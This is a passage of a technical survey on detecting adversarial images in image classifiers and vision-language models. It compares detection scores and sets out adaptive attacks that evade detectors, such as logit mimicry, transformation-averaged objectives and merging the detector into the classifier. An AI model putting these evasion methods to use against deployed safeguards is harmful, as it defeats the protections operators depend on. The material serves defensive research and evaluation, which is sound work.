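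LID estimates the dimension of a cloud of points from how the distances to a point's neighbours are spread out. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows roughly as r to the power d, so when d is large, most of the neighbours are close to the outer limit. If the distances were 1, 2 and 4, the estimate would be 1.4. If they were 3, 3.5 and 4, it would be 7.1. An image pushed away from all the clean images tends to have neighbours at similar distances, and so a high LID.

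These scores have a mixed record on ordinary classifiers. Yun and colleagues tested deep k-NN, which compares an image's activations with those of stored images at several layers. Against PGD, it reached an AUROC of 51.2% on CIFAR-10, barely above chance, and 78.0% on ImageNet. A LID detector reached 68.0% on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on ImageNet, but it was trained on adversarial images. LID detectors typically compute one value per layer and combine the values with a simple classifier trained on clean and adversarial images.

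The distances can be more useful when the features of different classes are better separated. In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025) attach a small network to each of several layers. They train these networks on clean images to draw the features of each class together and push different classes apart, so that an image stands out if its features move from one class towards another. They tested the method on three datasets and three classifiers against PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the TPR with precision, the share of flagged images that are adversarial.

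The added networks raised the average F1 of deep k-NN from 82.1% to 87.3% and that of deep neural rejection from 78.3% to 90.1%. Deep neural rejection trains a classifier at each of several layers and rejects images with inconsistent results. These figures are optimistic, because Mizrahi and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 separately for every attack, budget, classifier and dataset, which an operator who doesn't know the attack cannot do. Some rival detectors have F1 scores near zero, which is odd because a threshold that flags every image gives 66.7% on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images.

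### Mismatch between layers

Yun and colleagues start from how an attack's effect grows inside the classifier. They compare a clean image x with its altered version x′ at each layer k, and measure how much the difference grows from one layer to the next:

dₖ = ‖zₖ(x′) − zₖ(x)‖² / Dₖ, and Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / dₖ

Here zₖ is the vector of activations at layer k and Dₖ is its length. If the differences at four successive layers were 1, 1.2, 12 and 13, the growth factors would be 1.2, 10 and 1.1, and the second factor would make up 81% of their sum.

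Attacks tend to produce this kind of jump. Yun and colleagues tested 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. They set a limit on the growth at each step, based on the growth seen under harmless changes (crops, flips and random noise). On average, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at some step, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. The largest step accounted for 70% of the total growth in attacked images.

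An operator has only the uploaded image, with no clean original to compare it with, and so cannot compute these growth factors. The detector instead checks whether the layers fit together as they do in clean images. Its main part, recovery testing (RT), works as follows:

1. For each chosen layer, train a small network on clean images to reconstruct that layer's activations from those of the last layer before the logits.
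2. For a new image, compute the squared error eₖ between the reconstructed and actual activations at each chosen layer.
3. Apply softmax to the errors, which turns them into shares that sum to 1, and compute the entropy H of the shares. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal.
4. Combine the concentration and the size of the errors in one score, where m is the number of chosen layers:

RT = (log m − H) · log(average error)

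The score is 0.51 for errors of 1, 1 and 4 but 0 for errors of 2, 2 and 2, although both sets average 2. The score therefore responds to a mismatch concentrated in a few layers but can miss one spread evenly over all of them.

RT cannot check the logits, because no later layer exists from which to reconstruct them. Yun and colleagues add logit-layer testing (LT), which applies between one and six slight transformations to the image. They tune the transformations on clean images so that the features change but the prediction stays stable. Apart from small constants that prevent logarithms of zero, the score is

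LT = average of [log(H · Δp) − log Δz]

In this formula, H is the entropy of the classifier's original probabilities, Δp measures how far the new probabilities are from full confidence in the original label, and Δz is the average squared change in the features. A high score means the prediction is unstable compared with the features.

To combine the two scores, the detector ranks each one among clean images and converts the rank to a position on the standard normal curve. It then squares the two positions and adds them. For example, an image whose RT score is higher than that of 97.7% of clean images is at position 2. If its LT score is the median, at position 0, the combined score is 4. Because the positions are squared, an unusually low RT or LT score also counts as suspicious.

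The table gives the AUROC for two ordinary classifiers, ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, against attackers unaware of the detector:

| Data and attack | RT | LT | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 99.93% | 97.50% | 99.85% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 99.99% | 99.60% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack | 85.38% | 97.47% | 95.95% |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 94.31% | 96.18% | 97.60% |
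| ImageNet, PGD | 99.99% | 97.89% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 92.18% | 94.06% | 91.19% |

RT did worst against Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on ImageNet, the combined score did worse than either score alone. BEYOND, an earlier detector that compares transformed copies of the image using a separate pretrained network, reached 95.46% in the same test, but it needs about eight times as many additional parameters.

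### Detectors for vision-language models

Recent detectors also cover vision-language models, which relate images to text and have no fixed list of labels. CLIP, the best-known example, turns images and captions into vectors called embeddings and places matching pairs close together. It can classify an image by comparing its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog".

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues applied the distance scores to CLIP and to two models, ALBEF and TCL, that merge the image and text embeddings in a further network. They computed LID from several layers and the other scores from only the final image embedding. The attacks had an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. On a version of CLIP built on an ordinary image network, the nearest-neighbour score reached an AUROC of 99.65% for ImageNet and 100% for CIFAR-10.

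These near-perfect results may partly reflect the choice of attack, which targeted the same image embedding that the detector measures. When the attack on ALBEF targeted the merged embedding instead, the nearest-neighbour score fell from 98.60% to 51.92% on ImageNet, and the Mahalanobis score fell from 99.94% to 81.41%.

*GeoDetect* proves that adversarial embeddings lie farther from random clean embeddings, on average, than clean ones do. The proof assumes that adversarial embeddings are already more than three times as far from the region of clean embeddings as any clean embedding can be. That assumption can fail in practice. In a test of TCL on matching images to captions, with an attack on the merged embedding, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 32.89%, so the attacked images were usually closer to their clean neighbours than clean images were.

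The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses the image embedding rather than hidden layers. It compares the embedding with 70 general text prompts in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. It then reduces the similarities to 43 numbers, including the average for each category, the deviation from clean images and the change under a slight blur or shift. A small network trained on clean and adversarial images turns these numbers into a score.

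In a test with PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, a version of the detector restricted mainly to the category statistics had an AUROC of 94.69%, and the full version had 98.70%. At an FPR of 5%, the TPR rose from 74.10% to 92.85%, so a gain of 4 points in AUROC corresponded to a gain of almost 19 points in TPR. The measures of stability under slight transformations contributed the most.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the model's highest class probability was in several cases a better detection score than the more complex response profile. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on one version of CLIP, detection using the highest class probability reached 99.50%, compared with 91.68% using the response profile.

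*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that gives text answers to questions about images. SAEgis uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a layer's activations into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the activations. The list has 32,768 features, of which 64 are active at a time.

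SAEgis uses 800 clean and 100 adversarial images to find the features connected with attacks. It scores each feature on each image by multiplying the feature's peak activation by log(1 + the number of image positions where the feature is active). It then keeps the 256 features whose average score rises most from clean to adversarial images. A new image's detection score is the average number of these features active at each position. SAEgis sets the detection threshold using 100 other clean images, with a target false positive rate of 2%.

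When SAEgis combined three layers and the training and test images came from the same dataset, its average F1 was 97.3%. It is less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of images. In one test, the features and threshold came from natural images and the test images were medical. The single-layer version detected 92% of the adversarial images with a precision of 69.1%, so it also flagged about 41 of the 100 clean images. The three-layer version flagged about 13 clean images, still far more than the target of 2.

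### Attacks absent from the training data

A detector trained on adversarial images may recognise only the attacks it was trained on. Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured this by training one detector for each attack and then testing the PGD detector on all the others. The table gives the AUROC for one version of CLIP on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes. MI-FGSM is an iterative version of FGSM with momentum, and Flow shifts the positions of pixels instead of changing their values:

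| Test attack | CIFAR-10, trained on the same attack | CIFAR-10, trained on PGD | STL-10, trained on the same attack | STL-10, trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.59% | 90.35% | 98.23% | 93.40% |
| MI-FGSM | 98.58% | 95.07% | 96.98% | 94.06% |
| Flow | 99.91% | 96.60% | 99.48% | 92.30% |
| AutoAttack | 99.01% | 97.84% | 99.44% | 98.52% |

The PGD detector lost between 1 and 9 points. It lost the least on AutoAttack, which was only partly unfamiliar because it includes a variant of PGD.

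On ordinary classifiers, the drop in detection performance can be much larger. In the comparison by Yun and colleagues, the LID detector's AUROC against PGD on ImageNet fell from 98.09% to 52.56% when its training data excluded PGD. Their own detector has no such gap because it trains only on clean images, but its results still vary by attack.

A detector's accuracy also depends on the attack used to train it. In the ten-class ImageNet test by Metzen and colleagues, a detector trained on FGSM recognised FGSM images with 89% accuracy but images from the L2 version of DeepFool with only 61%. A detector trained on that version of DeepFool, a subtler attack, reached 84% and 85% on the same two sets. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly to other attacks. The pattern was more consistent for perturbation size. Detectors trained on small perturbations usually recognised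 large ones from the same attack, but those trained on large perturbations often failed on small ones.

SAEgis's results depended on which layers it used. On one set of natural images, the version using a single late layer had a TPR of 95% against M-Attack, a recent attack, when its features were selected using M-Attack itself, but only 35% when they were selected using the older SSA-CWA. With features selected using SSA-CWA, a version using the first vision layer reached 91%, and the three-layer version reached 99%. Combining layers may explain this recovery better than the sparse features do, because a simpler method that compared ordinary activations at the same three layers reached 100%. M-Attack was also not entirely unfamiliar, because SAEgis's layers were chosen in trials with FOA-Attack, which activates nearly the same early-layer features.

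### What the detector may have learned

A high AUROC doesn't show what the detector responds to. It may have learned a trace of one attack method, such as the regular pattern left by FGSM's equal-sized pixel changes. Such traces can be detected without the classifier's features. *FeatureLens* (2025) trains simple classifiers on 51 measurements of an image's frequencies, gradients, edges and texture. A detector network attached to an early layer could rely on similar cues, so its score might change when compression removes fine detail.

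A distance score responds to unusual features, whatever their cause. It can flag a clean image from an unfamiliar source and pass an adversarial image whose features look ordinary, as in the TCL test. RT responds to a mismatch between layers, which makes it less specific to one attack method. But a rare clean image may also produce such a mismatch, because the reconstruction networks learned only from typical clean images.

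These explanations also suggest that an attacker could evade detection by avoiding the trace, keeping the features close to those of clean images, or spreading the mismatch evenly over the layers. Tests with fixed attacks do not rule out any of these methods, so a detector that does well in such tests may still fail against an attacker who knows the detector.

Adaptive tests of the same detectors usually gave much worse results. Metzen and colleagues brought their own detector close to chance with an attack that also targeted it. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues made the attack minimise the detection score as well, then tested the images against a new batch of clean ones. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC fell from 99.99% to 67.82% for one version of CLIP, and from 99.75% to 51.38% for ALBEF. The LID score held up better in most cases, and its AUROC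 even rose from 74.26% to 89.83% against attacks on ALBEF's merged embedding. An attacker who knows the detector can always use the ordinary attack instead, so the rise suggests that the adaptive attack was poorly optimised, although the detector's settings also differed between the two tests.

The response profile's AUROC against PGD on CIFAR-10 was 98.87% in the standard test and 82.4% in a separate comparison where the attack also targeted the detector. The average F1 of the best detector Mizrahi and colleagues tested fell from 90.1% to 70.0%, only slightly above the 66.7% from flagging every image in a test set that is half adversarial.

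## Detectors that test whether a prediction survives a transformation

Ordinary adversarial images often lose their wrong label when transformed, while clean images usually keep their correct one. A detector can use this difference by transforming the uploaded image, running the classifier on both versions and flagging the image if the two predictions differ too much. It doesn't need to read any intermediate features. An adversarial image that gets nearly the same prediction both times has a low detection score, so surviving the transformation also helps it escape these detectors.

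### Comparing the two predictions

Let F(x) be the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the labels for an image x, and let t(x) be the transformed image. Detectors commonly compare the two lists in one of two ways:

- L1 score: Σᵢ |Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(t(x))|
- KL divergence: Σᵢ Fᵢ(x) · log(Fᵢ(x) / Fᵢ(t(x)))

The L1 score and the KL divergence are both 0 for identical predictions. The L1 score can't exceed 2, but the KL divergence has no upper limit and grows quickly when a label that was likely before the transformation becomes very unlikely after it.

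This constructed example has only two labels, one correct and one wrong, and uses natural logarithms:

| Image | Wrong label before | Wrong label after | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10% | 15% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Attack that ignores the transformation | 90% | 30% | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| Attack whose wrong label weakens but survives | 99% | 60% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Attack built for the transformation | 90% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

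The clean image and the attack built for the transformation get the same scores, because neither formula uses the correct label. At an L1 threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the image whose wrong label falls to 60% probability, although the survival rate counts that image as a success for the attacker. To pass the detector, an image has to keep roughly the same probabilities as well as the same label.

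If an adversarial image survives the transformation, with the classifier giving the wrong label a probability of at least p both before and after, its L1 score cannot exceed 2(1 − p). The other labels share at most 1 − p each time, so at most 1 − p of probability can move from one label to another. The L1 score counts that movement twice, once where the probability falls and once where it rises.

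### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used the L1 score with transformations that remove detail, which they call squeezers. These round each colour value to fewer levels, replace each pixel with the median of a small window, or smooth it using similar patches elsewhere in the image. The detector applies several squeezers and keeps the highest score, since the operator doesn't know which one will undo a given attack. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of a set of clean images exceeded it.

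"Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks" tested 11 attacks made without knowledge of the detector and counted only images that had fooled the classifier. The best combination of squeezers caught 98% of these images on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet.

Detection rates varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of Carlini-Wagner images but only 55% of images from an iterative version of FGSM and 21% from FGSM itself. The stability that helped FGSM images survive being photographed may also have helped them escape this detector. However, *AEGIS* found FGSM images the easiest to detect, so whether stability helps may depend on the detector.

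A squeezer is useful only if it leaves predictions for clean images mostly unchanged. Reducing CIFAR-10 photographs to two levels per colour disrupted so many clean predictions that the threshold had to rise to 1.9997, and the detector caught 1.3% of the attacks. The same squeezer caught 90% on MNIST, where the digits are already almost black and white.

An adversarial image's prediction can also change considerably without being detected on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the thresholds for the best squeezer combinations were 1.14 and 1.21. If the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of at least 50% before and after every squeezer, the score is at most 1, so the image passes on both datasets. On MNIST, where the threshold was 0.0029, the same guarantee would require a probability of about 99.9%.

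Xu and colleagues left for future work the question of whether the detector can resist an attacker who knows about it. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks, run at stronger settings, get past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

### Rotations, flips and combinations

The detector in Tian, Yang and Cai's *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Image Transformation* (2018) shifts and rotates each image in 45 combinations, records the classifier's ten logits for each version and passes all 450 numbers to a small network trained on clean and Carlini-Wagner images. It detected about 99% of Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the attacker was unaware of it, but an attacker with full access to the classifier and the detector almost always evaded detection.

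Tian and colleagues then varied each rotation angle at random by up to 5°. This raised detection of the full-access attack to more than 70%, and to 85% in one test on MNIST. When they gave the attacker the exact angles, detection fell back to zero. The higher detection rates therefore depend on the attacker not accounting for the randomness. Attackers usually account for it with EOT, which averages over many random angles, but the attack they describe doesn't do this. The CIFAR-10 test also used only 100 adversarial images for each setting.

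In *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) returned to a fixed formula, arguing that a simple rule is harder to circumvent than a trained network. Their detector computes the KL divergence between the classifier's predictions for an image and its mirror image. On ImageNet, the detector's AUROC was close to 1 for targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks and 0.966 for untargeted ones when the attacker was unaware of it.

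They also ran targeted attacks against the classifier and detector together. The table gives the share of images that passed at an FPR of 1%, with the average distortion on the 0–255 scale (L2 is an average per pixel here):

| Attacker | Temperature | Passed | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector | 1 | 2% | 0.75 | 12.4 |
| Aware | 1 | 100% | 1.64 | 18.5 |
| Aware | 0.12 | 53% | 7.54 | 51.5 |

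The temperature divides the logits before softmax, so a low value pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1. At a temperature of 0.12, the detector stopped almost half of the attacks, and the images that passed were visibly distorted. An attacker aware of the detector who would accept any wrong label needed an average L2 change of only 1.4, which was not easy to see.

The two-label example gives a reason to doubt the strong result at low temperature. Lowering the temperature to 0.12 raises the KL divergence of the attack that ignores the transformation from 0.79 to about 7. For the image whose wrong label falls from 99% to 60%, the same change lowers the divergence from 0.46 to 0.03. The score then depends mostly on whether the top label changes, so an attacker who optimises the image and its mirror image towards the same wrong label should have a good chance of passing. Bahat and colleagues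 instead attacked a single model that treats "adversarial" as an extra label. Some of those attacks may have failed because a suitable image was hard to find.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, found that no single transformation worked against every attack. They tested the Carlini-Wagner attack, FGSM and iterative FGSM on ImageNet photographs. Enlarging the image by 10% flagged 100% of Carlini-Wagner images, 73% of FGSM images and only 13% of iterative FGSM images, along with 13% of clean images. A 30° rotation flagged 78% of iterative FGSM images, but also 25% of clean ones.

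In this study, the iterative attack was harder to detect than FGSM, the reverse of the feature-squeezing result, so neither attack is always more stable. The Carlini-Wagner attack was the easiest to detect in both studies, perhaps because its minimal distortions are more fragile.

AdvJudge, the detector by Liu and colleagues, computes the KL divergence under nine transformations: noise, smoothing, fewer colour levels, removal of high frequencies, shifting, flipping, rotation, shear and rescaling. A small network combines the nine values. AdvJudge had an F1 score of 0.92 and an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 and 0.90 for the best single transformation. On 360 clean and 360 adversarial images, its precision was 92% and its TPR was 94%, which implies an FPR of about 8%. Liu and colleagues trained and tested the network on the same three attacks, and none of the attacks was designed to evade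 the detector.

### Images built to survive the detector's transformations

An attacker who adds the detector's transformations to EOT optimises the image to receive the same wrong label on every transformed version, so the detector finds little difference between the predictions. If a website also applies those transformations to uploads, a single optimisation can help the image both keep its wrong label after upload and escape detection.

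Nesti, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples by Input Transformations, Defense Perturbations, and Voting*, made 2,700 such images from ImageNet photographs. They optimised each image to keep its target label under shifts, blur and random noise, on three classifiers at once. They then tested existing methods based on other transformations, using one of the classifiers:

| Transformation | TPR, Carlini-Wagner images | TPR, surviving images | FPR in the test of surviving images |
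|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 98.6% | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| Swapping nearby pixels | 98.2% | 0.4% | 7.1% |
| Swapping nearby pixels, then removing noise | 98.6% | 4.8% | 11.1% |
| JPEG compression | 99.2% | 4.3% | 14.9% |

All four methods flagged the surviving images less often than clean ones, so an operator would have done better to flag images at random.

The attack had not included JPEG compression or noise removal, yet its images passed those tests too. Nesti and colleagues could not explain this, but suggest that stability under one set of transformations can carry over to others. An attacker may therefore not need to know which transformation the detector uses. Stability does not always carry over, however, since Shin and Song's images built for heavy JPEG compression failed under light compression.

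### Defence perturbations and voting

Nesti and colleagues responded by making surviving images fragile again. The operator prepares and uses a "defence perturbation" as follows:

1. Make a set of adversarial images that survive the chosen transformations, and add the clean originals.
2. Optimise one pattern of pixel changes to add to every image. With the pattern added, each image should keep its current label before the transformation but receive the correct label after it.
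3. For a new upload, run the classifier on the image, on the image with the pattern, and on a transformed copy of the image with the pattern.
4. Compute two KL scores from these predictions and flag the image if the larger one passes the threshold.

The detector needs both scores because the pattern has the side effect of making ordinary adversarial images more stable under the transformations. But adding the pattern usually changes the prediction for those images, so the detector can catch them before it applies any transformation.

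With random noise as the transformation, this method caught 94.4% of the surviving images at a false positive rate of 8.0%. It caught 95.4% of Carlini-Wagner images at a false positive rate of 11.9%. The older methods did slightly better on Carlini-Wagner images, which they flagged far more often than the surviving images.

The method relies on keeping the pattern secret. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who had the pattern could include it in the optimisation like any other transformation. They tested an attacker without it, who made a substitute pattern from different images and built 1,000 adversarial images to survive the substitute. The detector still caught most of them. Relying on a secret pattern is legitimate, because Kerckhoffs' principle allows a defence to depend on a secret key, but the test covers only one substitute pattern and no attacker with full access.

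They also combined three classifiers, each with its own detector, and flagged an image when at least two detectors did. Voting improved the AUROC in most comparisons, usually by less than 6 points. When the transformation was a rotation, voting lowered the AUROC by up to 6 points compared with the classifier Inception-v4 alone. Voting without the defence perturbation did not stop the surviving images, which the attacker had designed to fool all three classifiers.

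### The noise test and its defeat

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, developed a more sensitive test based on random noise. They noticed that noise tends to move an adversarial image's logits back towards the correct label, even when the predicted label stays the same. For the predicted label y and each other label k, their test computes

gₖ = average over η of [Zₖ(x + η) − Z_y(x + η)] − [Zₖ(x) − Z_y(x)]

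where Z stands for the logits and η is random noise. It then subtracts the average value of gₖ among clean images and divides by the standard deviation. The detector flags the image if the result for any label exceeds that label's threshold.

Suppose an adversarial image has a logit of 10 for the wrong label and 6 for the correct one, and adding noise changes the average logits to 8.5 and 7. The prediction stays the same, but the gap narrows from 4 to 1.5, so g is 2.5 for the correct label. If g has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on clean images, this image is 4 standard deviations above the mean.

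On CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of PGD images for the most accurate classifier, at an FPR of 0.2%. Roth and colleagues also evaluated it against an attacker who knew about the test and averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, which is EOT with noise as the transformation. The detection rate fell to 71.4–81.3% on three classifiers, with FPRs of 2.8% to 4.5%. They concluded that even an attacker aware of the detector could not evade it.

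Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, showed that a better attack could. They used a different CIFAR-10 classifier and targeted attacks with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives the test's TPR at an FPR of 5%. The noise levels are standard deviations for pixels scaled from −1 to 1:

| Noise level | Ordinary attack | Attack built to survive noise | Attack that imitates clean logits |
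|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

Building the images to survive noise helped them evade the test, but it still caught about half of them or more. The result depends heavily on the threshold. At a noise level of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the test caught only 3.6% of these images.

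The bottom row probably reflects the size of the logits before noise was added, rather than fragility. Noise of that strength pushes more than 90% of pixel values to their minimum or maximum, so almost nothing of the image remains, and the change in the logits depends mainly on how large they were to begin with. Hosseini and colleagues had set the ordinary attack to make very confident mistakes, which produces unusually large logits. An image built only to survive noise can keep these large logits.

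Their better attack, called logit mimicry, removes both abnormalities. For each label, the attacker averages the logits of clean images that receive that label, first without noise (h) and then with noise (h′). The attack then minimises

0.25 · ‖Z(x′) − h‖₂ + 0.75 · ‖Z(x′ + η) − h′‖₂

using the averages for the target label. The aim is to make the image respond to noise as a typical clean image with that label does, instead of making it as stable as possible. The resulting images were nearly as stable as clean ones. At every noise level, the test flagged less than half as many of them as of clean images.

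Hosseini and colleagues then trained a new detector on these images, a small network that takes the logits with and without noise as input. At an FPR of 5%, it detected 62.7% of them, so the imitation had left a pattern that a trained network could detect. When they added the new detector's loss to the attack's objective, the TPR fell to 1.7%, and the images still fooled the classifier every time.

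Repeated training did not make the detector robust to new attacks. In each of 25 rounds, the researchers attacked the detector and trained it on the new images. The final version caught 83.1% of the mimicry images but only 2.9% of images made specifically to defeat it, so its success against the previous attack was a poor predictor of its success against the next.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial images. That conclusion is broader than their evidence, which comes from one classifier, one dataset and one design of trained detector. The evidence against the original test is still strong. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes a separate attack, PGD with a custom objective, that also exposed flaws in that test.

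### Stable predictions and unusual features

All these detectors use the classifier's logits or probabilities. An adversarial image that survives the transformation is harder for them to detect because the signal they measure is weaker, although the noise tests show that the image may also need ordinary-looking logits to escape detection. A detector that uses intermediate features can respond to changes that don't affect the classifier's output.

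Suppose a classifier's last layer receives three features and computes two logits, which equal the first two features. The third feature has a weight of zero, so if an attack changes it from 0 to 50, the logits stay the same. Adding noise may not change the prediction either. A feature-distance score could still flag the image because that feature is rarely so large in clean images.

Features can also change a lot in real networks. Roth and colleagues found that PGD moved the features just before the logits much further than random noise of similar size did. They did not report this measurement for images built to survive noise. Such images might need an even larger shift to keep the wrong label on every noisy copy, which would make them easier for a feature-based detector to catch. Alternatively, their features might end up among those of clean images with that label, which would make them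 harder to catch.

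## Attacks that target the classifier and the detector together

An attacker who knows the detector can include its score in the optimisation, just as EOT includes a transformation. The attacker then searches for an image that receives both the wrong label and a low detection score. Several detectors that seemed to withstand such attacks failed when other researchers optimised the attacks better.

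### The weighted objective

Let s(x′) be the detector's score for the altered image and τ the threshold above which the operator flags it. A typical adaptive attack solves

minimise over x′: ℓ(x′) + λ · max(s(x′) − τ, 0), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label. The second term penalises a score above the threshold and is zero for any image that passes the detector. The weight λ sets how much evasion matters relative to misclassification.

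Carlini and Wagner used a penalty of this kind against a detector that flags images whose features are rare among training images with the same label. They minimised the distortion instead of fixing a budget, and weighted the two losses equally.

Many attacks leave out the threshold and add λ · s(x′) to the classifier loss, which can favor an image that fails. Suppose λ is 1, the classifier loss is negative when the image is misclassified, and the detector score is negative when the image evades detection. One image has a classifier loss of 2 and a detector score of −5, so it easily evades the detector but is still classified correctly. Another has −0.5 for both and succeeds. The totals are −3 and −1, so minimizing the total favors the image that fails. If neither term can fall below zero, the totals become 2 and 0, and minimizing the total favors the image that succeeds.

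### Adding survival

An attacker who also expects a transformation can average both terms over random transformations, as EOT does:

minimise over x′: E[ ℓ(t(x′)) + λ · max(s(t(x′)) − τ, 0) ], with t drawn from T and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

This three-part objective combines the EOT objective and the detector objective. The researchers who developed those two objectives did not publish the formula in this form. It fits a system in which the detector receives the transformed image. If the detector screens the original upload instead, s(x′) replaces s(t(x′)).

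An average over T can hide a complete failure. Suppose T contains two equally likely transformations. Under one, the image fools the classifier but the detector flags it. Under the other, the image passes the detector but the classifier labels it correctly. The image fools the classifier half the time and passes the detector half the time, but never does both at once.

A close precedent is the attack in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) on an early version of feature squeezing, a detector that compares predictions before and after removing detail from an image. The attack optimised each image to fool the classifier both with and without smoothing. He, Wei and colleagues kept only images whose L1 score from the detector was below 0.3076, the threshold that had worked best on MNIST. The score also covered a copy with fewer colour levels, although the attack used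 no gradient from that copy.

The attack succeeded on all 100 images sampled from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial images had an average L1 score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals, so they appeared slightly less suspicious than clean images under the detector's own measure. Surviving the transformations and evading the detector were almost the same goal here because the detector itself applied the transformations. The two goals could conflict more when the detector uses intermediate features and the transformation comes from elsewhere, such as a website's compression.

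### Ten detectors tested by adaptive attacks

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study covered ten detectors from seven papers. When the detector was itself a neural network, they merged it with the classifier into a single classifier G with one extra label, "adversarial". The ordinary labels keep their logits Z, and the extra label gets

(D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

where D is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the image. If the largest ordinary logit is 10 and D is 0.5, the extra label gets 15 and wins. If D is −0.5, it gets 5 and an ordinary label wins. An image that G assigns to an ordinary wrong label therefore fools the classifier and passes the detector, so the attacker can run a standard attack on G.

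The table gives the average L2 distortion that successful attacks needed, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 or a similar range:

| Detector | Data | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an "adversarial" label | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Metzen's network, which reads intermediate features | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
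| Density of features among training images | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement under random dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The first two detectors caught about 98% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about them, but evading them required only 10% to 13% more distortion, and evading Metzen's required 34% more. Carlini and Wagner found that five of the ten detectors made the classifier no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple data. On CIFAR-10, the attacks evaded all ten with invisible changes.

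MNIST results could be misleading in other ways. One detector examined the directions in which clean images vary least, and it separated adversarial images from clean ones on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference between the two to border pixels, which are almost always black in clean digits but tend to be slightly brighter after an attack. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. The density detector also failed on CIFAR-10, even against attacks not designed to evade it, because 80% of adversarial images had more typical features than the originals.

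Attacks on the dropout detector show how much the choice of loss matters. The detector randomly switches off parts of the network and flags an image if the predictions vary too much from one run to the next. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it with the merged classifier, the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then changed the loss so that many copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, would all give the same wrong label, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The new loss averages over randomness inside the classifier, just as EOT averages over random transformations.

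If the evaluation had ended with the first attack, the detector would have appeared to resist an attacker with full access. A later attack evaded it, but it was still the best of the ten detectors, and evading it on CIFAR-10 took about five times as much distortion as fooling the classifier alone.

Hiding the detector's parameters gave little protection. In a test of the retrained classifier, the attacker trained a copy on one half of the data and the defender trained the real classifier on the other half. Images made to defeat the copy also defeated the real classifier 98% of the time. They needed only 4% more distortion than images transferred between two undefended classifiers.

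### Combining weak detectors

He and colleagues tested whether several detectors with different weaknesses could together stop an attack. On CIFAR-10, they combined three of the ten detectors: the separate image network, Metzen's network and the density detector. Their system flagged an image if any of the three did, so the attacker had to lower the largest of the three scores. The attack still succeeded, and the average distortion rose only from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three.

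To find out why, they made images to evade one detector and tested them on the others:

| Attack built against | Evades the image network | Evades Metzen's network | Evades the density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Transfer between detectors explains only part of the combination's weakness. He and colleagues suggest that the combination is weak because images that evade one detector often evade the others, but fewer than a quarter of the images built against the density detector evaded either network. The high figures in the last column mean little because the density detector barely worked on CIFAR-10. The attack on the combination also doesn't depend on transfer, since it optimises against all three detectors directly.

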